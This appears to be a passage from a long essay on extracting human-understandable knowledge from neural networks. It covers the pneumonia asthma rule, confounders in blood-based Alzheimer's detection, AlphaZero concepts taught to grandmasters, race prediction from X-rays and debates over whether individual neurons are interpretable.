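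A small network trained directly on gene activity, without scGPT, identified stages better than the extracted algorithm did (about 0.50 against 0.47). It was worse at telling apart the two kinds of T cell (0.828 against 0.856) and at telling monocytes from macrophages. So scGPT's weights seem to hold information that helps distinguish similar cells, although the two methods also differ in how they were trained.

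Kendiukhov analyzed a compressed version of the algorithm and found that four components accounted for about two-thirds of its performance, measured by how much it lost when he removed them. Each component corresponded to genes typical of a well-known family of blood cells. This makes the algorithm easier to trust, but it also means that he extracted a new tool from the network without finding a new fact about blood, since the algorithm's main parts were things biologists already knew.

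### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a misleading medical rule predates these models. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper and colleagues, 1997) used the records of about 14,000 people to compare ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method, but that a program designed to learn readable rules from the same records learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

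Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death therefore described the records correctly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die under intensive care, that 20 in 100 would die without it, and that 11 in 100 other patients die. In the records, asthma then appears to halve the risk of death. This rule predicts well as long as asthmatic patients keep receiving intensive care, but if a hospital used it to send them home, 20 in 100 would die.

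Strictly speaking, intensive care is a step between asthma and survival rather than a confounder, because asthma leads to it. But as with the inspector in the orchard, the pattern is misleading because something outside the inputs produced it.

The neural networks were trained on the same records, so they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. An asthma rule extracted from one of them would have passed every test of faithfulness. It would have had high fidelity, and changing the asthma entry in a patient's record would have changed the network's prediction in line with the rule. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that a network might contain similar rules that nobody had spotted.

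Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model designed to be read. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a small surface for each important pair of inputs:

log-odds of death = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The asthma effect reappeared, this time in a form that a doctor could see and remove. The model could show the pattern, but explaining it took people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge about fragment length. A doctor will object at once to the claim that asthma protects against pneumonia, but has no basis for judging whether certain regions of the genome yield short fragments in Alzheimer's.

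### Telling disease from confounder

Goodfire says that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because it tracks the disease, or because it correlates with confounders. Liu, Li and colleagues warn in their review that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing both affect the lengths. Meals affect them too. Half an hour after eating, healthy people had significantly more short fragments and fewer long ones, and two hours later the change had reversed. If a memory clinic took its patients' blood soon after breakfast while healthy volunteers had not eaten recently, a classifier might separate the groups by how recently they had eaten rather than by whether they had Alzheimer's.

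Inflammation is harder to rule out. Curtis and colleagues were looking for undiagnosed cancer in patients with blood clots when they noticed that many patients without cancer had the fragment patterns of cancer patients. They then examined 882 people and found that patients with clots or one of three autoimmune diseases had patterns closely resembling those of advanced cancer. The strength of these patterns correlated with markers of inflammation in the blood. These patients had an even higher ratio of short to long fragments than cancer patients with little tumour DNA in their blood. Conventional cancer classifiers therefore gave many of them false positives.

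Those classifiers had worked in several earlier studies because the studies compared cancer patients with healthy people. Adding more people from those two groups would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when the classifiers were tested on people with other illnesses. Goodfire took a step in this direction by testing its classifier on Parkinson's patients, but people with lupus, clots, infections or memory problems from another cause would be a harder test.

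A new group of patients can expose a confounder only if the confounder behaves differently in that group. Data from a second hospital that also sends asthmatic patients to intensive care will confirm the asthma rule. The OPTIMA blood samples came from a different study, so a quirk of one laboratory is less likely to explain the result. But both groups came from Oxford, and inflammation may accompany Alzheimer's everywhere, so even testing patients from another city might not rule it out as a confounder.

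Researchers can test some possible confounders directly and cheaply. They can split one blood sample between two kinds of tube, or process half of it at once and half the next day, and see whether the 11 measurements change. They can take blood from the same people before and after a meal. They can also measure inflammation and compare people with and without Alzheimer's who have the same level. This last method only controls for confounders that researchers have thought to measure.

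Experiments that change the suspected cause can provide stronger evidence. Biologists can switch off a gene in cultured cells and see whether its supposed target responds, which is how they tell regulation from co-expression. The equivalent for pneumonia would be to assign patients to intensive care at random, which no hospital could ethically do with people it believes to be in danger. Researchers can't give people Alzheimer's either, but they could induce similar damage in animals or cultured brain cells and check whether shorter fragments appear in the same regions. They could also see whether the measurements return to normal in patients whose treatment removes some of the underlying damage.

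Pleiades is now in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, according to the trade magazine GEN, which also reports an "89% success rate" for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's but doesn't say how it was measured. The sites probably differ in which tubes they use and when patients eat, so a signal that held up at all of them would probably not be a result of sample handling, though it could still be caused by inflammation.

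## Chess concepts found in AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Several groups have looked for knowledge in chess networks, above all in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without using human games. They chose chess because a player can test a new idea against a strong program in an afternoon, whereas it may take years to find out whether short DNA fragments really indicate Alzheimer's disease. Findings can also be compared with centuries of published games and theory.

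AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position, gives every possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search uses those predictions to explore many lines of play before choosing a move.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked in the network for chess concepts that people already knew. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated more than a hundred known quantities for them, such as whether a player is in check or can capture the enemy queen. They then trained probes to predict these quantities from the activations of each layer at many stages of training. For many quantities, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. AlphaZero had learned to represent much of what chess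 teachers talk about, although its training did not reward it for resembling people.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the network's predicted result. Its only inputs were the differences between the two players' numbers of each piece:

predicted result ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + constant)

The tanh function keeps the answer between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). By about 128,000 steps, the weights had settled near the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. This relationship was already known, but anyone can read and check it.

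Human concepts explained less of what AlphaZero's later layers did. As AlphaZero grew stronger, one standard measure of threats became harder to predict from its activations, and so did a measure of material (the total value of each side's pieces) in the later layers. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into components without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

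Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without any search. They tested six textbook concepts, including control of the centre. In the early layers, their best method could tell whether a position contained a concept about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

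The conclusion that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable comes from comparing layers at different depths in a single finished network. But a deeper layer is not a more capable network. The last layers have to produce a judgement about a move, so the network may discard information about the centre once it has used it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess scored 1 to 12 percentage points lower on Chess960, according to the results table, although the abstract gives a drop of 10–20%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, but some of it may come from the probes, which were also trained only on ordinary positions.

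If human concepts fit the later layers badly, those layers might contain unfamiliar concepts, or they might contain nothing that deserves the name.

### From a line of play to a vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched those layers for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a vector, a list with one number for each unit in a layer. Their method looks for concepts that explain a plan, meaning a sequence of moves, and it has four steps:

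1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which the network prefers a different move from a version rated 75 points lower. A gap of 75 points means that the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so the difference between them is something AlphaZero learned late.
2. Run the search on the position. Keep the line of play it chooses and a line it considers clearly worse.
3. Record a layer's activations at each step of both lines.
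4. Find the simplest vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the worse line at every step.

To score a position, multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the results. Write v for the vector, and z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) for the activations at step t of the chosen line and the worse line. The search for v is then:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

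Keeping the sum small makes most of the numbers zero, so the vector involves few units. A vector of all zeros would also meet the condition, so the search has to exclude it. The inequality is reversed when a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

Here is an invented layer with three units:

| | Chosen line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2, 1, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Step 2 | 3, 0, 4 | 1, 2, 6 |

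The vector (1, 0, 0) fits because it gives the chosen line higher scores (2 and 3) than the worse line (1 and 1). The vector (0, −1, 0) is just as simple and also fits, with scores of −1 and 0 against −3 and −2. These two lines are therefore not enough to tell whether the plan involves more of what the first unit responds to or less of what the second unit responds to.

Schut and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by adding more comparisons, with worse lines that branch off one or more moves later. But a real layer can have 16,384 units, so many vectors that fit one position will fit it by coincidence. The researchers acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. They therefore filtered the vectors twice, first for whether another program could learn from them and then for novelty.

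### Teaching another program

For each vector, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions where the vector also scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one. They call these positions prototypes. If a vector stands for a real concept, a player who studies some of its prototypes should do better on the others.

The first student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. The researchers chose the latest version that agreed with the finished network about the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

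This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% limit on the student's initial agreement, so it doesn't mean that all the removed vectors were impossible to teach.

In the reported examples, students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play would have. However, students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good chess lessons in general, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a particular concept.

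### New compared with what

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of one kind, and again from k of the other:

novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

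Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and k is 1. If the main direction in human games runs along the first axis, it can supply the 3 but not the 4, which leaves an error of 4² = 16. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games runs along the second axis, the error is 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. A positive score means the vector can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. A vector had to score above zero for every value of k they tried.

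This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty test favored the vectors because Schut and colleagues had fitted them to AlphaZero's games. The test also measures how often an idea appears in games, rather than whether people know it. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom get to use it, for instance because their opponents see it coming.

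The same problem affects a more general comparison that Schut and colleagues offer as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in it. For example, if every position's activations were a mixture of the same two lists of numbers, the rank would be 2 however many positions there were. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of units in any layer.

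| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, as an informal measure of the number of concepts, so they searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

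We can infer very little from this difference about what people know. Both figures describe AlphaZero's network, and the only human data are positions from grandmasters' games, without the reasoning behind the moves. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, so we might expect its activations to vary more on positions from such games, even if grandmasters understood every position.

Schut and colleagues point out that the inputs have almost the same rank, which suggests that AlphaZero's positions aren't simply more varied. But the input rank doesn't capture how features of a position combine. Two collections of positions could have knights and pawns on the same squares overall, but pair them differently within individual positions. A network with many layers responds to such combinations, so its activations could differ in rank even when the inputs don't.

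### Four grandmasters

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) identifies the four grandmasters in the study's final test as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they had two hours in total to choose a move in each position. In the second, they had an hour to study AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

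The preprint gave the scores as percentages, and Schut and colleagues gave the counts in the journal version:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last player's total of 15 may be a misprint for 16. The journal version reports that player's improvement as 6 percentage points, and the preprint reports the final score as 44%. Both figures fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.

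Every player improved, but nearly half of the 11 extra correct answers came from a player who began with none and so could not have done worse. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The smallest standard error consistent with those counts is about 0.3. The average gain would still be well above zero, so the players probably did better in the third phase, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

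It is much less clear why the grandmasters did better. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so nobody could save the easy ones for last, but with only four puzzles, luck could still have affected the results. They recognise that the second phase may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, but answer that players this strong already look for unobvious ideas routinely. That is reasonable, but a grandmaster who has just seen 12 surprising solutions in a row has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next puzzle, whatever concept it illustrates.

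To help settle this, a control group of other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues used this control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and the random positions also produced some improvement.

Players can learn from a program without anyone extracting concepts for them. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another. This measure peaked in the years after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat a top professional in 2016, and then stayed above its old level. The rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't fully explain it. Still, professionals now play more like the engines they train with because they have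 studied the engines' games and evaluations. Kramnik, one of the four chess grandmasters, had similar experience, since he had already analysed AlphaZero's games as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' paper.

Recruiting more world champions is hard, but Schut and colleagues could have got a partial control by also testing each of the four players on the concepts taught to the others. If a player improved only on the concepts they had studied, priming would be an unlikely explanation. Because no two players attempted the same concept, the first player's zero could reflect a bad day, difficult concepts or difficult puzzles.

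The scoring also counted only AlphaZero's own move as correct, which is a separate problem because some positions have more than one good move, even though AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from scratch. In a famous opening where experts consider two replies equally good, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and the other two gave the second reply at least 88%. A player's move could therefore match one AlphaZero's choice but not another's. Schut and colleagues ignored worse lines that AlphaZero rated about as highly as its choice, which should have removed the most obvious ties. Another strong engine could check for any ties that remain.

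In the preprint, a correct move also counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses, but someone has to decide what the right reasoning was, and the method doesn't provide a written description of the concept to compare it with.

### The bishop's detour

In one puzzle, taken from the ninth move of a game, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a sensible central square, following the standard principles of developing pieces and controlling the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, a more aggressive square. Black can drive it away by advancing the h-pawn one square, and the bishop then retreats to e3.

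White's bishop takes two moves to reach e3 instead of one, which gives Black a free pawn move. But Black is about to castle behind that pawn, and advancing it weakens the king's shelter.

The weakness matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black's knight jumps away to uncover an attack on the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets Black capture the queen and recaptures with the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. White nevertheless has the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were still on its original square.

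*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the blog of the chess site Lichess, gives another reason for the detour. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, with a good position. That advance is weaker once the h-pawn has moved.

The post questions whether the players learned concepts at all. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and may think of doing so here, but they could still reject the move because they miss one reply deep in the variation. On that view, the grandmaster lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate rather than its ideas. This fits the puzzle well, since the detour is justified by a queen sacrifice four moves later, which works only because of one pawn. But this explanation accounts for the low scores in the first phase better than for the improvement in the third. An hour's study wouldn't make a world champion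 much better at calculating, though it might change which moves the champion calculates.

### Whether the players learned a relationship

Another puzzle for the same concept shows how hard the concept is to describe. Twenty-odd moves into the game, White makes a quiet queen move that protects one pawn and prepares to sacrifice another, in front of White's own king, to open up the position. Schut and colleagues suggest that in both puzzles White uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but this description would fit many good chess plans. They concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

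The researchers also tried to interpret the concept by linking it to known ones in a graph. It was connected to space (the amount of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces. These links are a useful hint, but a player can't learn from them when to provoke a pawn and when to leave it alone.

Nobody in the study stated a relationship in words. Schut and colleagues extracted a vector from AlphaZero and used it to select puzzles, and the players learned from those puzzles. The players may still have learned something they couldn't put into words, but better scores alone don't show that a network has revealed a new relationship. If a relationship is stated, as in "a late frost brings canker on heavy soil", people can check whether it is new, true and faithful to the network. Without such a statement, it is hard to tell whether the concept was new to the players. They called some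 ideas "something new" and "not natural", but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the individual elements were familiar and that the surprise lay in how AlphaZero combined them.

The players' improvement is also weak evidence that the vectors describe how AlphaZero chooses moves. AlphaZero's moves are excellent even if the vector used to group them doesn't correspond to a real concept, so a badly chosen vector could still have produced instructive puzzles. A study could measure what the vectors contribute by comparing how much players learn from puzzles grouped by concept and from puzzles grouped at random.

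Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, worked with explicit statements of chess ideas instead of reading a network's activations. They had language models write the ideas as short programs that return true or false for any position, and kept those that were true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. One idea is that the opponent's pieces are tied down to passive defence. To explain why the engine Stockfish ranks one move above another, their system picks ideas that tend to be true after the better move and not after the worse one, and puts them into words.

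Because each idea is explicit, Press and Golubev could test it on examples the system had not seen. They used eight positions that followed the better move, eight that followed the worse one, and eight in which the player started correctly and then went wrong. An idea's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly but fail on the third, which shows that it is a coincidence.

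The best language model averaged 29.6% with Press and Golubev's method and 3.1% when asked for explanations directly. Answering at random would average about 35%. The measure is hard on fixed rules, which tend to give the same answer for similar positions and so often get a whole group wrong and score zero. Fifteen titled players preferred the method's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes an even split. Press and Golubev say their score doesn't measure whether an idea reproduces the engine's reasoning.

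The two approaches could be combined. A grandmaster who had studied a concept could write down what they thought it was, and a programmer could turn the description into a yes-or-no test. Researchers could then measure how often the test picks out the same positions as AlphaZero's vector. They could also measure whether a second grandmaster improves on the same puzzles after reading only the description.

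## What makes an extracted relationship understandable to people

The grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves, but nobody in that study stated what they had learned. Whether they came to understand a concept depends on which of four meanings "understand" has. People who write about extraction use it to mean that a relationship can be stated briefly, that the statement uses familiar terms, that people can use the relationship, or that they know why it holds.

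### Four meanings of "understandable"

A short statement can still be hard to understand if its terms are unfamiliar. "Canker occurs wherever hidden unit 212 is above 0.4" has only one condition, but a grower can't understand it until somebody works out what activates that unit.

A relationship can be stated in familiar terms and still be impractical to use. Every chess player knows the words in this rule: with White to move, a position is won if White can give checkmate, or can make a move after which every reply leaves another won position. The rule is correct, and a player who could apply it in full would never miss a win, but from the opening position there are far too many lines of play to check.

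People can use a relationship without knowing why it holds. Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses for decades before Newton explained why planets follow them.

How well people need to understand a relationship depends on what they will use it for. Often they can only tell how far it extends if they know why it holds. For example, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia is short, familiar and easy to use, but only doctors who knew why it held could see that it was dangerous.

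### Why length is a poor measure

Researchers mostly report the length of a rule or formula because a program can count it. Length matters when a rule is very short or very long, but among rules of moderate length it is a poor guide to how easily people understand them.

The length of a relationship is an imperfect measure of how understandable it is, partly because length depends on notation. A rule such as "at least 5 of these 10" is short only if the notation allows counting. A new definition can also shorten almost anything. Once mathematicians had named the natural slope, they could say that a knot's signature is about half its slope, but this statement is short only because the definition of the slope contains the rest of the formula. Someone could also name a complicated combination of sines and exponentials and get an equally short statement, but the definition of the natural slope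 is worth learning because the slope has a geometric meaning of its own.

A formula can also contain short parts that nobody can interpret, like the 0.97ᴺ in the formula Kitouni and colleagues extracted from their nuclear networks. Some rules are short because they leave out the interesting part, as the blood marker rule left out the gene variant.

Testing people would be more informative, provided the test measures the right thing. The grandmasters' test measured whether they could use what they were shown. Press and Golubev instead asked titled players which explanations they preferred, but a player may prefer an explanation that doesn't help in the next game. Researchers could test the effect of length by giving two groups the same relationship, stated briefly to one and at length to the other. Both groups would then predict the network's output on new cases, to test whether they could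 use the relationship, and say where they expected it to fail, to test whether they knew why it held.

### Race in X-rays

The hardest cases are when a network has clearly learned a relationship that nobody can state, even at length. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe is close to impossible. The networks had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 (guessing would score 0.5) on chest X-rays from three collections covering about 209,000 patients, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from a collection they had not been trained on.

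Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. For each suspected cue, they tested whether it could predict race by itself, or whether the networks could still predict race without it.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
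| Age, sex, disease and build | Predict race from all of them together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Average brightness of tissue | Predict race from it alone | 0.50 |
| Body mass index | Use the images, but compare patients of similar build | 0.92–0.99 |
| Diseases | Use only images with no sign of disease | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Use images with the brightest areas capped | 0.95–0.96 |

No cue passed either test. The closest to an exception was a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, whose AUROC was only 0.75. This may mean that disease contributes something, or that balancing the data left too few images to train on.

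They also looked for the part of the image that mattered. When they divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering the areas that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUROC, but never below 0.67. Networks did well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, although the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise these images as X-rays. Prediction was still better than chance at a resolution of four pixels by four.

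Differences in how hospitals take X-rays don't seem to explain the networks' success, even though an exposure setting, for instance, would leave traces in every square of the grid. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also succeeded, and in two of the collections all patients had been imaged in the same places by the same process.

These tests can rule out a single strong cue that somebody thought of. They are much less able to rule out a combination of many faint ones, which Gichoya and colleagues accept might be partly responsible. By a rough calculation, if the cues were independent and their values followed bell curves, about 270 of them, each as weak as body mass index, would together give an AUROC of 0.98. The complete statement would then list 270 small differences in weight and shade, each in familiar terms, but reading it would probably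 not make a radiologist any better at the task.

The networks might instead use one simple cue that nobody has proposed. The two possibilities look much the same from the outside. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, so the networks' success doesn't reveal what causes the differences in the images. They also worry that a network trained to diagnose disease might pick up the same signal and make more mistakes for one group, and that a radiologist checking its work would have no way to see this happening.

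### Breaking a solution into parts

Mario Krenn, the physicist who hoped that colleagues would try SciNet on the rotation of galaxies, thinks that in physics too, computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because, in his view, the whole point of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he also thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable parts. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his views from an excerpt of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*.

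People can divide a solution into meaningful parts only if it has such parts and someone finds the boundaries between them. This has already worked in some cases. Cranmer and colleagues could read force laws from their graph network because they had divided it according to Newtonian mechanics, which they already knew. In the X-ray example, dividing the image into nine squares produced nine smaller problems, most of them as hard to understand as the original.

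A person can understand every piece of a relationship without understanding the whole, just as they can check each line of a long calculation and still not know why the answer came out as it did. If an AI tool names the pieces, the names may come from its own training data, as the experiments with trained interpreters suggested. Krenn's remedy seems most promising for relationships that are long but orderly. It seems less promising for a list of 270 faint cues, because those can't be broken down any further.

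Some scientists might also reject Krenn's premise. An engineer who can predict when a plasma will become unstable may be content to use the predictions without understanding them. Krenn's complaint is about the purpose of physics, so better predictions wouldn't resolve it.

### Teaching the concept instead of stating it

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has redirected her work towards transferring at least some of the knowledge in neural networks to people, according to Newsroom America. She starts with the learner, using an idea from education called the zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can manage with help. A concept is worth teaching if it falls inside this zone, but teaching one far beyond it would be wasted effort for now. She tested this approach in the grandmaster study.

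Hall and Vold similarly argue in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns* that people should treat AI as a teacher as well as a tool, and should learn how AlphaGo won at Go instead of just regretting that it did.

Teaching has one advantage over extracting a statement because the learner's existing vocabulary doesn't limit what can be taught. People learn many concepts from examples before naming them. If enough players came to recognise the same pattern in AlphaZero's puzzles, one of them could coin a word for it, and people could then use the word to state relationships that nobody could state before. Mathematicians did something similar when they defined the natural slope, although they had a formula to attach the word to.

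The summary reports that it is hard to judge how completely the grandmasters understood the ideas, that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers. Kim has no guarantee that people will learn anything from complex scientific networks, but she considers the attempt urgent, partly because she has young children and wants them to be able to become experts in something and still have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

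The doubt about puzzles may be too strong, since doctors could practise on X-rays or blood tests with known diagnoses and get immediate feedback. But the feedback would reward right answers however the doctors reached them. A doctor who improved might have learned the network's relationship or found a different one, and without a statement of either relationship there would be little to compare. The doubt about peers is harder to answer, because other scientists can test a stated relationship without meeting the person who found it, but can test a trained intuition only by testing the person who has it.

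### Categories that people don't use

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that much of the difficulty comes from misreading. His evidence concerns single hidden units, which he calls neurons, in networks trained on images and text. A famous neuron in an early image classifier called InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as proof of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same one. Superposition was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

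When Cammarata looked again, he found that the neuron responds to a sharp V shape that opens outward, according to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), an article in Chinese on his work. Foxes' faces and rising flames activate it too, while soft, round shapes suppress it. The neuron looked muddled because people sort the world into animals and vehicles, and the shape it responds to appears in both.

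A network need not sort pictures as people do. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) describes experiments in which monkeys learned many visual rules, such as animate versus inanimate, and applied them to new pictures. The monkeys failed on categories that depend on culture, which made them more like networks trained only on images than like people.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a similar case for language models. He says neurons grow offshoots as they learn, and describes one that began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In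 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models, tools and standards, and Cammarata says the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

That last choice is the weak point of the argument. A determined analyst can find something in common between almost any two things, so a label like "V shape" is only as good as its predictions. One of Cammarata's tests checks such predictions. An AI agent described each of 200 randomly chosen neurons, and agents then used only the descriptions to write new text that should activate the neuron and similar text that shouldn't. DeepTech reports that, for the descriptions the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the text meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar text. So most of the labels predict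 something, though a label can pass this test and still miss other things the neuron does.

Two studies from November 2026 support him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), concludes that neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". It is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author, a combination that seems arbitrary without knowing the neuron's effect on the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

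Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes, secondhand, several other researchers who are less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture. Cammarata agrees that the work isn't a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

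The measurements are least encouraging for combinations of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token (a word or part of one) for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if people could understand every neuron, the explanation of any one prediction might still get longer as models grow.

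For discovery, Cammarata's argument matters most when a component matches nothing on a list of known concepts, which is a problem in both the nuclear and the protein networks. The V-shape neuron shows that a component can look meaningless only because its category is missing from the list. Everyone already knows what a V is, so the neuron doesn't show that networks hold concepts people lack. A readable neuron is also closer to a word than to a relationship, and someone still has to find out how the network combines it with others and whether the result is true.

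### Proofs written by a model and digested by people

Mathematicians can now also get new knowledge from a network by letting it write down a result that people make sense of afterwards. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it with the company's language model Fable 5.

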